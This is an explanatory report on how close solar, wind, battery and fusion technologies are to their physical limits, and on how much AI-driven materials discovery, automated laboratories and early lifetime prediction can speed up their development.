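Ordinary lithium-ion batteries store far less, because most of their electrodes' weight is material that only holds the lithium. A fully charged graphite electrode has six carbon atoms for every lithium atom, so 72 grams of carbon hold 7 grams of lithium. *Anode Material Options Toward 500 Wh kg−1 Lithium–Sulfur Batteries* reports up to 300 Wh/kg for lithium-ion cells and describes exceeding 400 Wh/kg with electrodes of this kind as difficult.

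Replacing the graphite with lithium metal removes much of this dead weight. The laboratory cell in *A 700 W⋅h⋅kg−1 Rechargeable Pouch Type Lithium Battery* reached 711 Wh/kg, and the lithium–sulfur cell in *Ultra-lightweight rechargeable battery with enhanced gravimetric energy densities >750 Wh kg−1* did slightly better. That is less than a third of the theoretical maximum for lithium–sulfur. A working cell also needs an electrolyte, metal foils to collect the current and a casing. In lithium-ion cells, such parts can make up half the weight or more, according to Frith, Lacey and Ulissi (2023), in *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*. *Structure Matters* reports a consensus that highly optimised lithium–sulfur cells can aim for about 550 Wh/kg. One laboratory cell has already exceeded that, so such practical estimates are better treated as engineering judgements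 than as physical limits.

The table compares these ceilings with the best devices and typical products. The device figures for wind and gas are rounded, and the lithium-ion ceiling is practical.

| Technology | Ceiling | Best device | Typical product in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar | 29.4% | 28.1% (cell), 26.4% (module) | about 24% (module) |
| Silicon–perovskite tandem | up to 43% | 35.5% (small cell), 29.4% (large module) | not yet in mass production |
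| Wind turbine | 59.3% | about 50% | about 45% |
| Gas plant burning at 1,600 °C | 85% | about 64% | 55–60% |
| Lithium-ion battery | about 400 Wh/kg | about 300 Wh/kg | 160–275 Wh/kg, depending on chemistry |
| Lithium–sulfur battery | 2,500–2,600 Wh/kg | over 750 Wh/kg (laboratory) | not yet in mass production |

### Why cost can fall when efficiency can't rise

A solar module's price per watt is its price per square metre divided by the watts each square metre produces. At the end of 2025, the average price was $0.09 per watt, according to the solar industry's annual roadmap, ITRPV (2026), or about $22 per square metre for a module with 24% efficiency. If efficiency rose to 33% and the price per square metre stayed the same, the price would fall to $0.065 per watt, and efficiency gains couldn't lower it much further.

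But no law of physics fixes the price of a square metre of module. The price depends on how much material the module contains, how quickly the machines work, how many modules come out faulty, and what energy and labour cost. Glass and metal will always cost something, so the price has a floor, but manufacturers can lower that floor by using less of an expensive material or replacing it with a cheaper one.

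Most of the fall in battery prices has come from cheaper production rather than higher energy density. Frith and colleagues report that the price of lithium-ion cells fell from about $5,000 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 to $101 in 2021, a factor of about 50. Over roughly the same period, the energy stored in a kilogram of mass-produced cells rose from 120 Wh to 270 Wh, a factor of 2.25. If the price per kilogram had stayed the same, the price per kilowatt-hour would have fallen by only a little more than half. The remaining factor of 22 came from making each kilogram more cheaply. Solar module prices show a similar pattern, falling by about 26% each time cumulative shipments double.

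Some of the savings come from using less material. Manufacturers saw silicon crystals into thin wafers, and each cut turns a layer 49 micrometres thick into dust. The ITRPV roadmap projects that this loss will shrink to 36 micrometres within ten years. By then the most common type of wafer should be about 115 micrometres thick, so almost a quarter of the crystal would still become dust. Methods that need no saw exist, but the roadmap projects that they will have less than 1% of the market in 2036. In batteries, cobalt has fallen from 60% of the weight of the positive electrode's active material to 6% in one widely used type. At January 2022 metal prices, the raw materials for that type cost $54 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $135 for the older material.

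Better packaging can also increase the energy a battery pack holds without new chemistry. Frith and colleagues describe packs of lithium iron phosphate cells, a cheap and comparatively safe type, in which manufacturers fit large cells directly into the pack instead of grouping them in modules first. The cells then fill 64% of the pack's volume rather than the usual 35 to 40%, so a car can carry about 1.7 times as much energy in the same space. That is a larger proportional gain than raising a solar module's efficiency from 24% to 33%.

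### New kinds of cell

Tandem solar cells and lithium-metal batteries have more room for improvement than silicon modules, but both tend to wear out too soon. Electric & Hybrid Vehicle Technology International describes two laboratory battery cells. One stored 551 Wh/kg and still had 80% of its capacity after 180 charge cycles. The other stored 603 Wh/kg but fell to 80% after 60 cycles. A driver who charges twice a week would reach 60 cycles in seven months.

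Companies are trying to bring such batteries to market anyway. The Chinese company Ganfeng has started making a 500 Wh/kg cell in small batches, according to electrive's *Ganfeng starts pilot production of 500 Wh/kg solid-state batteries* (2026), and says its 400 Wh/kg cell has passed 1,100 charge cycles. A 500 Wh/kg cell stores nearly twice as much energy per kilogram as today's good lithium-ion cells, so such cells would let robots work longer between charges if they prove durable and affordable.

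Perovskites have a similar problem with light. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a tandem cell of perovskite and organic material that converts 28.04% of sunlight and kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. If the light was as bright as full sun, a panel in a place that gets the equivalent of 1,500 hours of full sun a year would receive the same dose in five months, while solar plants have to last about 20 years.

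Perovskite cells are also hard to make large. The best one without a silicon layer reaches 28.0% efficiency but covers only 0.05 square centimetres, while a 0.72-square-metre perovskite module reaches 19.3%. Manufacturers still need a way to make large, even films quickly. Faster manufacturing would help ordinary silicon modules much less, because factories could already make about 1,460 gigawatts of them a year and shipped only 706 gigawatts in 2025.

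### Is there much left for AI to find?

Silicon solar modules and wind turbines are mature technologies that leave little for AI to discover. A perfect silicon module would produce only 1.2 times as much power as a typical one does now. ITRPV expects ordinary modules to reach 26.3% efficiency in ten years, slightly below the record module of 2026, so much of the remaining work is to make what laboratories have already made, but cheaply. New kinds of battery have often disappointed. For example, Dyson, a maker of household appliances, bought the solid-state battery company Sakti3 for $90 million in 2015 and wrote off the investment three years later.

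People who expect more from AI can accept these limits and still argue that it could help lower costs and improve newer devices, where the open problems often require searching through many possibilities. In the cell that Xinhua describes, for example, the perovskite contains iodine and bromine, which tend to separate under light. The researchers slowed this separation with a single additive that keeps the two evenly mixed while the film forms, then changes under light into another molecule that holds them in place. Chemists could try an enormous number of other additives, and software that picked better candidates would save them many failed attempts.

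The quality of the data may limit how well such a search works for batteries. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *From theoretical energy to practical utilization*, warn that many laboratories test lithium-metal cells with far more electrolyte and lithium than a real product could carry, which can hide how the cells fail. In a comparison by Frith and colleagues, a typical laboratory coin cell has well over 30 grams of electrolyte per ampere-hour, while a cell from a Volkswagen car has 1 gram. An AI trained mainly on data from coin cells could easily recommend materials that fail in the car.

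On balance, the figures suggest that energy technologies have less room to improve in efficiency than in cost and battery performance. They don't show how much of the possible cost reduction could come from better design and how much will only come from building more factories and learning from them.

Nobody can tell from a physical limit how soon a technology will approach it. LONGi's tandem cells improved from 33.9% efficiency in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026, or about 0.6 percentage points a year, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. At that rate they would take more than twelve years to reach 43%, though physics would equally allow three years or fifty. Lithium–oxygen batteries have one of the highest physical limits of any battery, yet research on them is still at an early stage. Silicon cells have very little room left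 to improve, but the world's installed solar capacity still grew by 31% in 2025, from 2,176 to 2,844 gigawatts.

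## How much laboratory testing can AI replace or shorten?

To develop a better battery material, a team has to choose a compound, make it, check that the resulting powder is that compound, and measure how long it lasts in use. Software now does much of the choosing. The time it can save in the other steps depends heavily on whether a measurement takes minutes or months.

### How a computer proposes a crystal

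*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, November 2023) describes GNoME, Google DeepMind's search for new inorganic crystals. Software replaced some of the atoms in crystals from existing databases with others, which gave more than a billion candidates. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate and rejected most of them. For the rest, a slower simulation called density functional theory (DFT) calculated the energy from the behaviour of the electrons. The results were added to the network's training data, and the cycle ran six times. Over those six rounds, the share of the network's picks that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

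The network is a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow physical simulation. It lets researchers reserve density functional theory (DFT) calculations for promising candidates.

A crystal counts as stable here if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds, so its status can change as new compounds are found. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in older databases, but only 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another. Before GNoME, about 48,000 crystals were listed as stable. The new structures removed at least 5,000 of them from the list, and a later search could remove some of the new ones too.

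Researchers can then filter such a list for a particular use. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 crystals that might conduct lithium well enough for a solid electrolyte, 25 times as many as an earlier study had found. Checking this properly requires simulating how the atoms move, and the usual method is limited to hundreds of atoms for hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). They also used the GNoME data to train a faster surrogate for this step. But ten years of battery life is roughly a billion billion times longer than the usual simulation. Such screening can suggest how easily lithium moves through a fresh crystal, but not what happens to the crystal after a thousand charges.

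### Stable on paper

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), announcing DeepMind's results in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, described 380,000 stable materials that "could power future technologies". Two experienced chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), reviewed samples of the database in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They thought the methods promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

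Cheetham and Seshadri's main complaint about GNoME concerns temperature. The DFT calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, where every kind of atom has its own fixed place. But chemists make most inorganic materials in hot furnaces, where similar atoms tend to mix at random. One GNoME entry, for example, has terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a furnace they would almost certainly mix, and the product would be a close variant of a known lanthanum compound. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the full database and could match every one to a known type of crystal.

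Other entries describe materials that could exist but would be of little use. Over 41,000 of the 384,870 entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. Actinium is too scarce to use in batteries, since ore containing a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

A crystal can also be stable and ordinary but still hard to make. Stability only means that the atoms would stay in the right arrangement once they reached it. The starting powders may first form a different compound and then stop reacting, as a ball can come to rest in a hollow halfway down a hill.

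Other chemists had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, which is good evidence that many of its predictions are right. It is weaker evidence that GNoME speeds up discovery, because those chemists did not use it. *From prediction to realization*, a later article on AI and inorganic materials, reports that only several hundred of the millions of structures AI had predicted to be stable had been made. A forum essay, *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon*, says its author knows of no new material that has come out of GNoME, though that is one person's knowledge and not a survey. Still, such a long list of candidates would be worth much more with a quick way of making them.

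### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab at Berkeley is an automated laboratory in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out (many researchers call this a self-driving lab). In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of compounds that density functional theory (DFT) predicted to be stable or nearly stable. For each compound, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways of making it. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target compound, a second program suggested another recipe based on the failed result and calculated reaction energies.

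The original paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new materials out of 58 targets, and 43 with some human help.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 claimed successes and concluded that none was a new material. They accepted that the robots and recipe planning were impressive but objected to the last step, in which software matched each powder's X-ray pattern to a crystal structure. An ordered compound can give almost the same pattern as its disordered version or a mixture of known compounds. The software checked whether the pattern fit the target compound but too rarely tested whether known compounds would fit as well. By their count, two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

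*Nature* later published an *Author Correction*, which *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) dates to 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called 4 inconclusive. The corrected result is therefore 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

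This doesn't fully settle the argument with Leeman and colleagues, because the A-Lab counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That rule is sensible for testing whether robots can follow a recipe from a computer, but it is a poor way to count discoveries.

According to the corrected paper, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. Recipes modeled on published ones accounted for 30 of the 36 successes, and the loop of failing and trying again accounted for only six. The loop also saved work, because once the A-Lab had observed how two powders react, it could partly predict the results of other recipes. In some cases, this let it skip up to 80% of the recipes.

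Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Two more targets formed after people reground some of those samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures. Chemists routinely regrind samples, but the A-Lab's software had no option to do it. For three other targets, the calculation was probably wrong. In one case, DFT gave a poor score to a lanthanum–manganese oxide that laboratories regularly make, so a different compound that may not be stable became the target. More furnaces would not have solved that problem, though the failed attempts did expose the error.

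### Faster experiments, and fewer of them

Automated laboratories have become much quicker since then. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It still needs people. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), Sargent's research group, which has built seven automated laboratories, took two hours to test 30 catalysts that help turn carbon dioxide into other chemicals.

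A platform at North Carolina State University ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of one every six minutes, to make lead-free nanocrystals shine more brightly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. The reactions took place in tiny flowing droplets. An instrument measured the light from each product, and the platform used the result to help choose the next recipe. Serial experiments are slow only when the property of interest takes a long time to measure, and brightness can be measured quickly.

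Robots are also taking over delicate lab work that people used to do by hand. A robot at Shanxi University in China made about 100 stacks of atom-thin graphene layers, set at precisely chosen angles, in 200 hours, according to Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures*. In separate attempts at one special angle, nine of the 16 devices the team measured became superconducting, but only at extremely low temperatures. An expert the newspaper interviewed considers the field far from application.

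These laboratories promise faster experiments, and good software should also reduce the number needed. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this reduction. It divides the number of experiments an ordinary strategy needs to reach a goal by the number the AI needs. The median ratio is 6, and savings tend to be larger when there are more ingredients and settings to vary.

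The comparisons behind the sixfold saving most often use random sampling as the ordinary strategy, but chemists don't pick experiments at random. If an experienced chemist reaches the goal with a third of the experiments that random sampling needs, the AI would halve her work instead of cutting it by five sixths. Comparisons with human experts would settle this, but they take time and their results depend on which expert takes part. In most comparisons, researchers run no new experiments and instead test how quickly the software would have found the best entry in a table of old results. Of the 111 studies of automated laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues found, only 40% included any performance comparison.

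So far, these results end with a recipe, a catalyst or a measured sample, and none of these accounts follows a material from an automated laboratory into a product on sale. This is unsurprising, because the laboratories are young and IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) puts the average time from laboratory to deployment at 20 years. *AI Could Help Bridge Valley of Death for New Materials* (Dreves, 2025) describes a 2025 workshop of more than 50 specialists, where participants wanted automated laboratories to account for cost and large-scale production from the first experiments. At present the software usually optimises a single property that an instrument can measure quickly, and durability is much harder to optimise this way.

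### Guessing a battery's life from its first weeks

Researchers measure how long a battery cell lasts by using a machine to charge and discharge it until it can hold only 80% of its original charge, which takes 250 days for the 1,000-cycle cell in the earlier example. Cells also age when unused, so a full assessment includes storing other cells at various temperatures.

A battery cell's capacity hardly changes at first, so it is a poor guide to when the cell will fail. Severson, Attia and colleagues found a better one in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019). They ran 124 commercial cells of one type to failure under 72 fast-charging schedules, and the cells lasted from about 150 to 2,300 cycles. They measured how much charge each cell had delivered by the time its voltage fell to each level, and compared the resulting curves for cycles 10 and 100.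 Cells tended to fail sooner when the difference between their two curves varied more across voltages. A model based on measurements from the first 100 cycles predicted the total life of unseen cells with an average error of 9.1%.

For the 1,000-cycle cell, that means a lifetime estimate after 25 days, with a typical error of about 90 cycles. That is easily accurate enough to tell a cell that will last 600 cycles from one that will last 1,000, but not to choose between 950 and 1,000.

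Attia, Grover and colleagues used early prediction to choose tests as well as shorten them. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), their software looked for the best of 224 ways to charge a cell in ten minutes. It found good ones in 16 days, whereas testing all 224 to the end would have taken more than 500. This comparison also overstates the AI's advantage a little, because a sensible engineer wouldn't have run every test to the end. But choosing tests and shortening them both save time, and the two savings multiply.

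All of this work used one type of cell, with lithium iron phosphate and graphite electrodes. *Discovery Learning Accelerates Battery Design Evaluation* (2025), by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, describes a newer method that aims to apply lessons from old designs to new ones. They trained it only on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 large, flat cells of eight designs. It predicted the average life of a design with an error of 7.2%, and they estimate that it saves 98% of the testing time compared with normal industrial practice.

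That is a substantial step, because manufacturers change the size and design of their cells far more often than the basic chemistry. But the small and large cells were all lithium-ion, and lithium-metal and lithium–sulfur cells can fail in other ways. Lithium can grow into needles that pierce the barrier between the electrodes, or side reactions can use up the electrolyte, and then the cell may fail quite suddenly. A model trained only on lithium-ion cells has no examples of these failures, but may still predict the new cells' lifespan with high confidence. Researchers have to run a fair number of the new cells to failure to learn whether early signs exist and what they look like.

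An average lifetime also hides rare early failures, which matter to a car maker that puts thousands of cells in each vehicle. If 100 cells all pass a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fails, the maker must test about 3,000 cells and see no failures. Prediction might reduce that number if it can identify weak cells in advance, but confirming that it can would also require testing many cells, including enough weak ones.

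### Making ten years pass in fifteen months

Engineers had a way of shortening durability tests long before AI. Most chemical reactions go faster when it is hotter, so a hot cell should wear out sooner. Testing under harsher conditions than normal use, so that wear appears earlier, is called accelerated ageing. If a single reaction causes the wear, the Arrhenius equation gives the gain:

ageing speed-up = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T(use) − 1/T(test))]

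Here Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction must overcome, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin), and both temperatures are in kelvin. For a barrier of 0.5 eV, normal use at 25 °C (298 K) and a test at 60 °C (333 K), Eₐ/k is about 5,800 and the difference between the two fractions is about 0.000352, so the exponent is 2.04 and the speed-up is about 7.7. The test then reproduces ten years of ageing in a little over 15 months.

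The result is very sensitive to Eₐ. If the true barrier is 0.4 eV, the cell ages only 5.1 times faster, and the same test covers less than seven years. At 0.6 eV, it covers about 15 years. Researchers can estimate the barrier by testing at several temperatures and measuring how much the lifetime changes between them, but the cooler tests, which are most informative about normal use, are also the slowest.

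A worse problem arises when heat causes a failure that would hardly matter in normal use. Suppose a solar cell can fail in two ways. At 25 °C, a slow reaction at one of its contacts, with an energy barrier of 0.5 eV, would ruin it after 20 years, and the breakdown of one of its ingredients, with a barrier of 1.2 eV, would ruin it after 200 years. At 85 °C, the contact reaction runs 26 times faster and would take about nine months to ruin the cell, but the breakdown runs about 2,500 times faster and ruins it in 29 days. An engineer who blames the contact reaction would multiply 29 days by 26 and predict a life of two years at 25 °C, when the cell would actually last 20.

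Something similar can happen in perovskite solar cells. Standard tests for solar panels include long periods at 85 °C, and some perovskites contain methylammonium, a small organic ion that breaks down in the heat and leaves as gas. The best-known of these perovskites also changes its crystal structure at around 55 °C, so a test at 85 °C ages a different structure from the one present on a mild day.

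Heat tests can also overestimate a cell's lifetime. Suppose the layers of the same solar cell expand by different amounts each morning and separate after three years of warm days and cool nights. An oven at a constant 85 °C would not reveal this failure, so the predicted lifetime would be far too long. In perovskites, charged atoms also drift in the light and partly return in the dark, so a cell can lose power by day and recover some of it overnight. For this reason, a consensus statement on testing perovskite solar cells (Khenkin et al., 2020) added tests that switch between light and dark.

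Careful accelerated ageing can still be informative. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated aging of all-inorganic, interface-stabilized perovskite solar cells*, tested sealed, methylammonium-free cells at temperatures up to 110 °C under constant light. At 110 °C, the cells took more than 2,100 hours to lose a fifth of their efficiency. The team used the way the degradation rate changed with temperature to predict that the same loss would take about 51,000 hours at 35 °C, or 24 times as long. That would be 34 years at 1,500 hours of full sun a year. But the cells with the best protective layer didn't degrade at 35 °C during the experiment, so nobody observed what eventually makes them fail at that temperature.

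AI could make accelerated ageing tests more useful. It might fit several failure processes to the data at once, choose the temperatures that best distinguish them, or detect early that a heated cell is failing in an unusual way. These uses are plausible, but the software would need data from cells that have aged under normal conditions, and a new type of cell has no such data yet. Old panels and batteries from the field would help with familiar designs. Fusion materials face radiation as well as heat, which makes realistic ageing even harder to reproduce.

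### Would a thousand laboratories solve it?

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who builds automated laboratories, thinks the main obstacle to finding useful molecules is now "the hard, tactile work of making and testing new physical matter" rather than a shortage of ideas (*AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, 2026). Some molecules take months or years to make, and the ones that AI rates most highly often disappoint. He says that even the best automated laboratories work quickly only when the problem suits their equipment. Sticky powders and thick liquids are still difficult for robots to handle.

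The case for building many more of these laboratories also rests on the view that making and testing hold research up, so governments should pay for more of both. IFP says that automated laboratories can run hundreds of experiments a day and could compress years of research into weeks or months. It wants an $80 million American programme and notes that Canada has already put more than $500 million of public and private money into the field. The journalist David Rotman, whom MIT News quotes, writes that companies in this area could cut discovery "from decades to a few years or less" if they succeed.

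The University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory plan a larger, shared laboratory that would run 100 to 300 experiments a day for researchers across the United States, according to UChicago News' *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University also wants to connect laboratories so that each can use the others' results and repeat less of their work. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines can already do each part of science separately, and that the central problem now is joining the parts.

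How much this helps depends on the length of the test. Suppose finding a good battery material takes six rounds, and each round depends on the one before. In every round, a laboratory makes and measures 1,000 candidates at 20 a day, which takes 50 days, and then puts the best through a 250-day cycling test. Ten laboratories could make and measure the candidates in five days. Early prediction could shorten the cycling test to 25 days, but the winner of the last round would have to stay in testing for the remaining 225 days, because customers will want a measured result.

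| | Each round | Whole search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, full tests | 300 days | 1,800 days | 1 |
| Ten laboratories, full tests | 255 days | 1,530 days | 1.2 |
| One laboratory, early prediction | 75 days | 675 days | 2.7 |
| Ten laboratories, early prediction | 30 days | 405 days | 4.4 |

Having ten times as many laboratories helps little here on its own. It becomes worthwhile once early prediction has removed most of the waiting, and even then the final test takes more than half of the remaining time. Extra laboratories would help much more with a catalyst or a nanocrystal that an instrument can evaluate in minutes, because there would be no such wait.

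Better ideas could reduce the number of rounds. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". He was thinking mainly of biology, and his company sells AI for scientific reasoning, but he may be right about materials too. An AI that understood why the first electrolyte failed might find the right one in two rounds. By the table's figures, two rounds with early prediction would take one laboratory 375 days, slightly less than ten laboratories need for six rounds. That is the most hopeful case, and it still includes more than seven months of waiting for the last cell.

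Many laboratories might be most useful for producing the data that early prediction lacks. A new chemistry has no record of failed cells with which to train a model. Ten well-equipped laboratories could charge and discharge 1,000 different cells of the new type at the same time until they failed, and the results could train a model for all later rounds. The researchers would have to run the full 250-day test once for the new chemistry, and could then use the shorter test as long as new versions kept failing in the same way as the old ones.

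## Can AI bring fusion power forward?

AI has sped up several parts of fusion research, but many of the remaining questions concern conditions that only a new machine can create. No existing machine has yet reproduced the conditions inside a fusion power plant. Fusion researchers also share a small number of large machines, whereas a battery laboratory can wear out a thousand cells at once and learn from every failure.

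### How the machines work

Most fusion projects aim to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a fast neutron, which carries 80% of the energy. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million °C, so it is a plasma, and it would cool at once if it touched a solid wall.

A tokamak holds the plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, created partly by coils and partly by a strong electric current through the plasma. If the current becomes unstable, it can cause a disruption, in which the plasma collapses within thousandths of a second and releases its energy onto the wall. A stellarator creates the whole field with external coils, as NS Energy's *QI Stellarators Move Into the Spotlight for Fusion Commercialisation* explains. It needs no current in the plasma and can in principle run continuously, but its coils have complicated, twisted shapes.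 In laser fusion, lasers compress a small capsule of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart, without a magnetic field to hold it. A power plant would have to repeat this several times a second.

Physicists measure progress by the plasma gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. A gain above 1 is a scientific milestone, but a power plant needs much more. Suppose a tokamak heats its plasma with 50 megawatts (MW) and has a gain of 10. It produces 500 MW of fusion power, which together with the heating makes 550 MW of heat. Turbines with an efficiency of 40% turn that heat into 220 MW of electricity. If the heating system wastes half the electricity it uses, it draws 100 MW. Magnets, pumps and cooling might draw another 50 MW, which leaves 70 MW to sell. At a gain of 5, the same plant would generate 120 MW and use 150 MW. It would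 need a gain of 6.5 to power itself.

No tokamak has reached a gain of 1. The European machine JET came closest, with 0.67 in 1997. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, passed 1 in December 2022, when its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules (MJ) to the target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ. But the lasers consumed about 422 MJ of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. By April 2025, NIF had raised the output to 8.6 MJ, only about 2% of that electricity.

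### What AI has sped up

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned in a simulator that rewarded it for keeping the plasma close to a target shape. It then ran the real machine without further training, adjusting the coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several difficult shapes and once held two separate plasmas at once. Engineers normally design new controllers for each new shape, so the method can save them much work. But a plasma in TCV lasts only about two seconds and produces hardly any fusion.

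Another network has helped to prevent tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, letting heat escape. A team led from Princeton trained it on records of past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to estimate how likely the plasma was to tear. The network could give up to 300 milliseconds' warning. In experiments the team published in 2024, a controller used these estimates to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape, keeping the pressure high without letting a tear develop.

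Surrogate models have brought the largest gains in speed. Heat escapes from a tokamak mainly through turbulence, which takes a long time to simulate. A team that included Jonathan Citrin ran a turbulence model 300 million times and trained a neural network on the results. In 2020, they reported that the network cut simulation time from hours to tens of seconds, with predicted temperatures and densities that differed from the original model's by 1 to 15%. The original model was already an approximation, so the network's errors add to the model's.

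A newer surrogate helps protect SPARC, the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building. It predicts which parts of the inner wall lie in the magnetic shadow of other parts and so escape the worst of the heat. CFS and two national laboratories trained it on about 1,000 simulations that each take around half an hour. The surrogate takes a few milliseconds, but its first version covered only 15 tiles near the bottom of the machine.

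In laser fusion, simulations have failed badly, and AI has proved good at correcting them. Simulations led NIF's designers to expect success by 2012, but the early shots fell far short, and success took another ten years of experiments. For the shot of December 2022, NIF scientists built a model that combined many simulations with measurements from earlier, similar shots. Before the lasers fired, they used it to estimate the probability of success at more than 70%. Such forecasts can save a lot of time, because NIF needs several days to set up and carry out a shot of this kind, according to the American Nuclear Society's *In transition*. But the forecast also depended on data from the earlier shots.

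CFS hopes to do more of its experiments on a computer. It is developing a digital twin of SPARC with the chipmaker Nvidia and the engineering company Siemens, and its Genesis Mission project has the same aim. Bob Mumgaard, the head of CFS, said the twin would "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization", according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. This is easy to believe for tasks such as checking whether parts fit together or planning their assembly, but harder for the plasma, because SPARC hasn't produced one yet. Until it does, the twin's plasma simulation is based on other tokamaks, and CFS has no measurements from SPARC to correct it with.

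Stellarators may have more to gain from AI than tokamaks, since their performance depends largely on the shape of the magnetic field, which designers can calculate in advance. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Crack 70-Year Fusion Puzzle, Paving Way for Clean Energy* describes a 2025 method, based on new theory rather than AI, that speeds up the design of fields that keep fast helium nuclei inside tenfold. The German company Proxima Fusion has published more than 150,000 computed plasma shapes that others can use to train AI models.

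According to NS Energy, Proxima also says that optimising the physics and the engineering together allows it to go straight to a demonstration machine instead of building several devices over decades. This would skip most of the rounds in the earlier twelve-round example. The plan is risky because it depends on how well the company can build what it has designed. In 2008, the US Department of Energy cancelled a partly built stellarator at Princeton that had run far over budget and behind schedule because its coils had to meet very tight tolerances.

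### The 59-year-old conjecture

In September 2026, two papers refuted a 59-year-old conjecture about magnetic fields in fusion reactors, with help from AI models made by companies other than Google. In October, the website TechRadar wrongly credited Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, reporting that it had helped to overturn the conjecture within a few hours (Udinmwen (2026), in *'It’s over, AI won'*).

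The conjecture concerns a plasma at rest, in which the magnetic force has to balance the pressure everywhere:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p

Here B is the magnetic field and p the pressure. The equation implies that each magnetic field line stays on a surface of constant pressure. For good confinement, these surfaces should be nested like the layers of a ring-shaped onion, with the highest pressure in the middle. Such solutions are easy to find for a perfectly round tokamak. The mathematician Harold Grad argued in 1967 that smooth solutions with nested surfaces don't exist without symmetry like the tokamak's, though he later allowed for isolated exceptions. If he was right, the smooth, perfectly nested surfaces that stellarator designers aim for might be impossible.

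Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor were the first to disprove the conjecture, in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (2026). They planned the proof in detail in July, then used GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models to fill in technical details and write a version that a computer can check. In their solutions, the magnetic field vanishes along the centre line of the plasma, so nobody would build a reactor based on them.

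Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, gave exact formulas for magnetic fields that look more like a stellarator's. He found them with GPT-6 Astra Pro and checked every equation by hand. One simple family of solutions starts from a known round solution in which the pull of the bent field lines grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. Stretching this field along one horizontal axis and squeezing it along the other preserves that proportion, so the new field is no longer round but still balances the pressure exactly.

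The third paper, the one behind the TechRadar story, was *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (2026), by Issan, Citrin and colleagues, including Landreman. It extended Landreman's earlier solutions, whose fields looked the same after half a turn about a horizontal axis, by adding a parameter that removes this symmetry. Landreman had suggested that problem in September, along with finding solutions that repeat more than twice around the ring. In November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026) described such solutions, which Gemini 4 agents had helped to find under human guidance. In the same month, *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026) gave a solution with no symmetry at all, and *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) extended the result to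 plasmas tied in any kind of knot.

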